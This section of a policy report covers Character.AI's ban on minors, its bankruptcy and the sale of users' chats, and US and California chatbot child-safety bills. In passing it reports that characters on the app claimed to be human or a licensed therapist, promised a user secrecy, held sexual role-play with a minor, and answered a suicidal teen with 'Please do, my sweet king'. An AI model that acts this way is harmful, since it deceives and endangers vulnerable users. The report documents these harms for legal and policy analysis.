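### The ban on open-ended chat and Kentucky's suit

In autumn 2025, while Garcia's case was pending, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with characters. The company called the steps "more conservative than our peers", as Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Garcia had asked senators for something similar that September.

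The ban shows that the company could offer the app without this feature for minors. Garcia could have made only limited use of it at trial, because a federal rule generally prevents plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective. The rule exists so that companies are not afraid to make such improvements. The ban works only if the company can tell who is under 18.

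The day after the settlement became public, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued Character Technologies in state court, accusing it of marketing its app as harmless entertainment when the app "encourages suicide, self-injury, isolation, and psychological manipulation." Kentucky was not a party to the families' agreement and could pursue its own case. An unredacted version of the complaint became public in October 2026. The state's claims are still allegations, although some rely on the company's own records.

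### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises a reorganization or sale. The company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company told the court its high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits had left it without enough cash to continue as it was.

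Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported that by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without its legal costs, so the families' lawsuits do not fully explain the bankruptcy. Garcia's remark about a shell looks more accurate in hindsight, but the company ran the app for two more years after the Google deal.

Disney made the first offer, $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of Character.AI's technology. The year before, Disney had sent the company a legal demand to stop using its copyrighted characters. Under the sale rules, competing bidders had to offer at least $21.7 million, and Disney would receive a $700,000 fee if it lost, according to Rijo (2026) in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*.

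### The states and the chat records

The company's assets included users' conversations with characters, in which they had said things they might not tell anyone else. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that on October 14, a coalition of states told the bankruptcy court that any sale had to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". According to Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026), the chats up for auction included those of 2.1 million minors.

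The states' filing included an example from consumer groups that had tested the app. A character posing as a therapist promised that whatever the user shared would stay "just between you and me." In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) quoted the promise and argued that the judge should pause the sale until he knew how the company had built its models and whether it had any right to the data behind them. Jones acknowledged the argument for a quick sale, that the assets lose value during a delay. That loss could hurt the company's creditors, possibly including injured families.

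On October 30, Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the bidding rules, and he approved the rules on November 4. Rijo (2026) then found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft contract for the remaining assets contained none of the nine conditions the states had set. The judge's approval covered the auction rules and not the sale itself, so the states could still ask for privacy protections in the final order.

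Character.AI announced the winners of its bankruptcy auction on December 2 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC would take over the app, the brand and the AI models for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney would get its license for $20 million.

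Adult users' chat histories would move to the new owner with their accounts. The company said it would not transfer under-18 users' accounts or any data associated with them. This answers much of the states' objection, but probably not all of it, because a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 may count as an adult in the company's records. The buyer would also get the models, and Garcia had alleged that the company used conversations like Sewell's to develop them.

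As of December 5, 2026, the court had approved neither sale. It had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete both deals around the end of the month.

The bankruptcy probably changes little for the families if Character.AI has already paid them. If it still owed them money in October, they would have to claim it alongside other creditors and might recover only part. They could not easily seek the money from the new owner, because the company is asking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Google is not bankrupt, so whatever share it agreed to pay should be safe.

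## The bills and laws that followed

On September 18, 2025, two days after the hearing, Hawley asked Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap to hand over all their communications about chatbot policies by October 17. He cited the three parents and told the companies that recent testimony had widened an investigation he had opened into Meta the month before, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

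These requests could have produced the internal documents that Garcia's testimony lacked. It is unclear what the companies handed over, or whether Character.AI replied. Hawley had offered to discuss confidentiality for sensitive material, so the companies may have handed over documents that the public has not seen.

Hawley also overstated the evidence in the letter. He wrote that the companies' products "are responsible" for grave harm to children, though no court had decided that. He also said more than 70 percent of American children were using chatbots, apparently applying Common Sense's figure for teenagers to all children.

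### The GUARD Act

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act (S. 3062), a bill to restrict companion chatbots for minors, on October 28, 2025. Parents attended the press conference (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). Blumenthal says the bill "directly resulted" from work that he and Hawley began in 2023, including the hearing with Garcia and Raine (Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*). So the parents' testimony contributed to the bill, but the senators were already working on AI before Sewell died.

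The Judiciary Committee rewrote much of the bill, and the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) prints both versions. The original covered chatbots designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapy. The new definition depends on how the chatbot behaves. It must simulate a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction with the user. It must also show persistent affection, engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or keep up a persona while presenting itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity. The chatbots Sewell talked to, which played *Game of Thrones* characters, would easily meet this definition.

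On the day the law took effect, a company would have to freeze every existing companion account and restore only those whose owners proved they were adults. New users would have to do the same when they signed up, and the company would have to shut out anyone it identified as a minor. It could accept a government ID, age information from a bank, app store or phone operating system that had itself checked an ID, or any other commercially reasonable method, but not a typed-in date of birth. It would also have to recheck accounts periodically, collect as little data as possible, and never sell or share that data.

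The original bill would have required these checks for every chatbot, including general assistants such as ChatGPT, but the committee limited them to companion chatbots. Other requirements still apply to nearly all chatbots and to users of any age. A chatbot must disclose at the start of each conversation that it is an AI, and it may not claim to be human or a licensed professional. It must also state, at the start and at regular intervals, that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

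The committee dropped a requirement to repeat the AI notice every 30 minutes. The change matters more for companion chatbots than for most software, because a user can return to the same conversation for months. If the company treats that as one conversation, the user might see the notice only once.

Breaking these rules could cost a company up to $250,000 per violation, up from $100,000 in the original bill. The bill also creates two crimes, each with a fine of up to $250,000 per offense and no prison term. One covers making a chatbot available while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or describes such conduct to them erotically. The other covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to kill or injure themselves or commit violence. The original version of the second crime also protected adults and covered chatbots that "encourage"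 or "promote" suicide.

If this law had been in force in April 2023, Character.AI would have had to check Sewell's age and refuse him. If he had got past the check, perhaps through an adult's account, one character's claim to be a licensed therapist would still have broken the law, as would any character's insistence that it was human. The sexual conversations could have led to a fine if prosecutors had proved knowledge or recklessness. The suicide offense would have been much harder to prove from the public record. The character wrote "Please do, my sweet king" in reply to Sewell saying he was coming home, and the committee had removed "encourages", the word that would have best fit that reply.

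Garcia could not have sued under the GUARD Act, because it has no private right of action, which would let injured people sue. The US Attorney General would enforce it, and state attorneys general could seek court orders but not money. The bill probably would not have covered Google, since the revised version applies to whoever makes a chatbot publicly available to consumers.

### The committee vote and the bill's status

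The committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, by 22 votes to none according to Fox News. Fox News also reports that Garcia testified that day, which is probably a mistake. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says she attended the vote in person, and *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, says that parents "watched". Blumenthal called the session a markup, a meeting at which senators amend and vote on a bill, normally without witnesses. The remarks Fox News attributes to Garcia also closely match what she told the subcommittee in September 2025.

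Hawley demanded an immediate vote in the full Senate and threatened to force one. The committee sent the bill to the Senate on May 11, and it seems to have gone no further. In November, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) described efforts to pass child-safety measures as part of the annual defense bill. The measure Hawley and Durbin had placed in the Senate's version concerns lawsuits over child sexual abuse on online platforms, not companion chatbots. Unpassed bills expire when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs unless the Senate and House pass it before then.

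### The AI LEAD Act

Garcia's suit depended on persuading a judge that an app could be a product. The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) would settle that question by treating AI systems as products under federal law. Durbin introduced it with Hawley on September 29, 2025, and one of its findings refers to teenagers who died after a chatbot exploited them. But according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Durbin had previewed the bill at the hearing where Garcia spoke, so her testimony that day can't have been the reason he wrote it.

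The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would let an injured person, or that person's legal representative, sue an AI developer in federal court. The plaintiff could argue that the developer designed the system carelessly, failed to warn adequately, broke an express promise about the system, or released it in an unreasonably dangerous condition. A design claim would normally require showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A warning claim would succeed only if the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. Developers usually wouldn't have to warn about obvious dangers, but the bill presumes that a danger is not obvious to anyone under 18.

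This would have removed one of Character.AI's main defenses against Garcia's allegations and helped her against others. The bill defines design to include the choice of training data and unexpected behavior by the system, so she would have had less need to separate the app's design from the words it produced. She could have proposed an age check or a filter as the alternative design. She would still have had to prove that the defect caused Sewell's death, and Character.AI could still have raised the First Amendment, which Congress can't override by statute. Her case against Google would have depended on whether contributing technology made Google a developer of the app.

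The bill would have helped Jane Doe more directly. It makes terms of service unenforceable if they waive a user's rights, close off a legal forum or unreasonably limit liability. That would probably have defeated both the arbitration clause and the $100 cap that Character.AI relied on against her son.

The bill would also apply to harm from before it became law, as long as the suit was filed afterward. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg raised due process and fairness concerns about this. The objection has some force for the bill's new duties, since a company could not have designed a product to meet a standard that didn't yet exist. It is weaker for conduct that was already negligent under state law.

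In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Senator Hawley's office, Durbin argues that the bill's threat of lawsuits will make companies design for safety from the start. The bill has stalled, and *AI LEAD Act*, a page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us, lists no action since the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. Durbin is retiring in January. On November 16, 2026, he and Hawley introduced a narrower bill that would stop companies from using previously signed arbitration clauses when a minor is harmed online. Their hearing on it the next day focused on Roblox, the gaming platform.

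### California's SB 243

Of the three main measures, only California's has become law, and state lawmakers had finished voting on it days before the Senate hearing. State Senator Steve Padilla's bill dates from January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. The Assembly passed it on September 10 and the state Senate on September 11. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

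Garcia did more for this law than the dates of her Senate testimony suggest. According to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Senator Padilla's office, she testified for the bill at multiple hearings in California and joined Padilla at a press conference to call for its passage. After the signing, she said California had ensured that companion chatbots could not talk to a child about suicide, though the law does less than that.

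The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) covers AI systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer-service bots, video-game bots that discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly state that it is not human. Every operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, publish its details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

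An operator must tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to an AI and, by default, remind them to take a break at least every three hours of continuous use. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them or directly telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Starting in July 2027, operators will report each year how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use, and the state will publish the data.

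Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Families can therefore rely on a clear legal duty that the company owed its users, whereas Garcia had to argue in Florida that such a duty existed.

Under a law like this one, Character.AI would have had to refer Sewell to a crisis line when he told a character he was thinking about suicide. This is the part of the law that best addresses her allegations, though it might not have helped on his last night, when none of the published messages mentioned suicide. The sexual conversations would mostly have fallen outside the law, which restricts images and direct urging but not written role-play. Sewell chatted for two hours every evening, so he would not have received the three-hour reminder. Because the law doesn't require operators to check ages, the protections for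 minors would have applied only if Character.AI knew his age.

### Garcia's requests compared

The table covers the main requests Garcia made at the hearing, in her written statement and in her answers to Senator Booker. The two federal bills would meet a request only if Congress passed them.

| Garcia's request | GUARD Act (bill) | AI LEAD Act (bill) | SB 243 (California law) |
|---|---|---|---|
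| Safety testing before release | Not met | Partly met: poor testing could support a lawsuit | Not met |
| Disclosure of companies' research | Not met | Not met | Partly met: protocols and referral counts only |
| Real age checks, and no chatbots for under-18s | Partly met: companion chatbots only | Not met | Not met |
| Protection for state product liability law | Partly met: spares state laws at least as protective | Partly met: overrides state law only where they conflict, and allows stronger protections | Met: leaves other legal duties in place |
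| No romantic or sensual output to children | Partly met: bars minors from companions and fines sexual output | Not met | Partly met: sexual images and direct urging only |
| Crisis protocols | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Parents' access to children's data | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| No First Amendment defense for exploiting children | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| No forced arbitration for children | Not met | Met | Not met |

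The three measures complement each other fairly well. The GUARD Act would bar children from using companion chatbots, SB 243 addresses crises that arise during use, and the AI LEAD Act would let families seek compensation after a child is harmed. None of them would give parents access to their children's conversations.

### California's second attempt and other measures

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. The bill was a conditional ban on companion chatbots for minors, though F3 Law's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* (2025) describes it simply as a ban. According to Mealey's *California Governor Vetoes 1 Chatbot Safety Measure* (2025), it would have allowed only chatbots that could not encourage self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating. Newsom objected that these conditions were so broad that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total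 ban". His objection was reasonable, because no developer can guarantee that a language model will never produce a given kind of statement.

Eleven months later he signed a compromise. Adam's Law (SB 1119), named after Adam Raine, makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harmful output, including romantic role-play, excessive flattery and emotional manipulation that isolates a child from family and friends. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Padilla's office, also lists risk assessments before release, independent audits, time limits that only a parent can change, and a right for families to sue over certain violations. Companies must notify a parent when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm. The law is much closer than SB 243 to what Garcia asked for, although it commemorates another family's loss. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts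 laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI, which the Raines are suing, supported the law.

Lawmakers in other states had also introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, found that technology companies were trying to shape these laws to exempt some of their key products. Such exemptions matter because an assistant can also serve as a companion, as Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT showed.

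Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, unveiled the SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) on June 23, 2026, with Adam Schiff of California as lead cosponsor. *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes it as a federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control. Schiff's interest is easier to trace to the Raines than to Garcia. In an October 2025 letter to the Federal Trade Commission about chatbots, he described Adam Raine's death at length but did not mention Garcia or the hearing (Senator Schiff's office, 2025).

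### Objections to age limits

The most practical objection to the GUARD Act is that a company can't check children's ages without checking everyone's. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, acknowledged that the revised bill accepts more kinds of proof of age than the original, but said they still tie a user to a real-world identity. Millions of Americans have no current government ID or account at a major bank. Others might stop using chatbots to protect their privacy. A man who talks to a chatbot about his drinking, for example, may be less willing to do so once he has uploaded his driver's license. The bill's limits on keeping and sharing data reduce the risk to privacy, but a company can still be hacked while it holds the data.

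California's Adam's Law uses a lighter method, a signal that gives the app only a user's age bracket. This reveals less about the user, but the signal is only as reliable as the age information behind it.

Civil liberties and privacy groups also find the bill's language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*, and EFF considers even the revised definition unclear at the margins. For example, a 16-year-old might ask a general assistant for help with an essay and mention that she has been crying all week. If the assistant responds kindly and asks how she is feeling the next day, it may be engaging with "emotional disclosures" in a way that simulates a relationship. A cautious company might train it to change the subject, which would be worse for her than a kind answer and a crisis number.

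That example is also the best argument that age limits could deprive teenagers of useful support. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) warned against blanket bans and age verification and preferred parental controls, transparency and targeted safeguards. Newsom similarly wrote in his veto message that adolescents need to "learn how to safely interact with AI". The sponsors see the same use differently. Senator Chris Murphy said at the October press conference that nearly 70 percent of teenagers were turning to chatbots as a substitute for friendship, leaving them more isolated. The Common Sense survey doesn't support that number, and there isn't good evidence yet on whether such use helps or harms most teenagers.

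Doe's family had used parental controls, but her son still spent months on the app. Parents also have to know that a product is dangerous before they restrict it. But a ban takes the decision away from parents who know the danger and would still allow the product. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) makes a similar complaint about a related Senate bill.

The sponsors have mostly answered free-speech objections with the families' experiences. Blumenthal predicted at the markup that his colleagues would "hear a lot about the First Amendment" from lobbyists and urged them to listen to parents instead. This may persuade senators, but a court would want a legal argument. The bill's fines for sexual output to minors are probably the easiest part to defend in court, because the government has more power to restrict such material for children. The ban on companions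 is more vulnerable, since it would also keep a 17-year-old from an innocent conversation with a fictional detective if the character kept up an emotional relationship with him. Supporters could reply that the ban regulates a type of product, not particular ideas. The committee seems to have anticipated a challenge, because it added a clause to preserve the rest of the law if a court struck down one part.

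### Federal and state law

Garcia asked Congress not to preempt state AI laws, and neither federal bill discussed here would do so broadly. The GUARD Act would leave in place any state law at least as protective as its own rules. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict and would let states adopt stronger protections. California could therefore keep Adam's Law if both bills passed.

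Supporters of preemption argue that companies would otherwise face different rules in every state. Ambrose warned that this patchwork would complicate compliance without protecting children much. That is a reasonable concern for a small developer. But there is still no federal chatbot law to replace state rules, and a weak national standard that displaced California's law would leave children there less protected than they are now.

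Congress has not resolved the issue. The House overwhelmingly passed a package of online child-safety measures on June 29, 2026, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences with the Senate's versions left its future unclear. A Senate committee later advanced four bills, some of which deal with chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. For now, states can still write their own chatbot laws.
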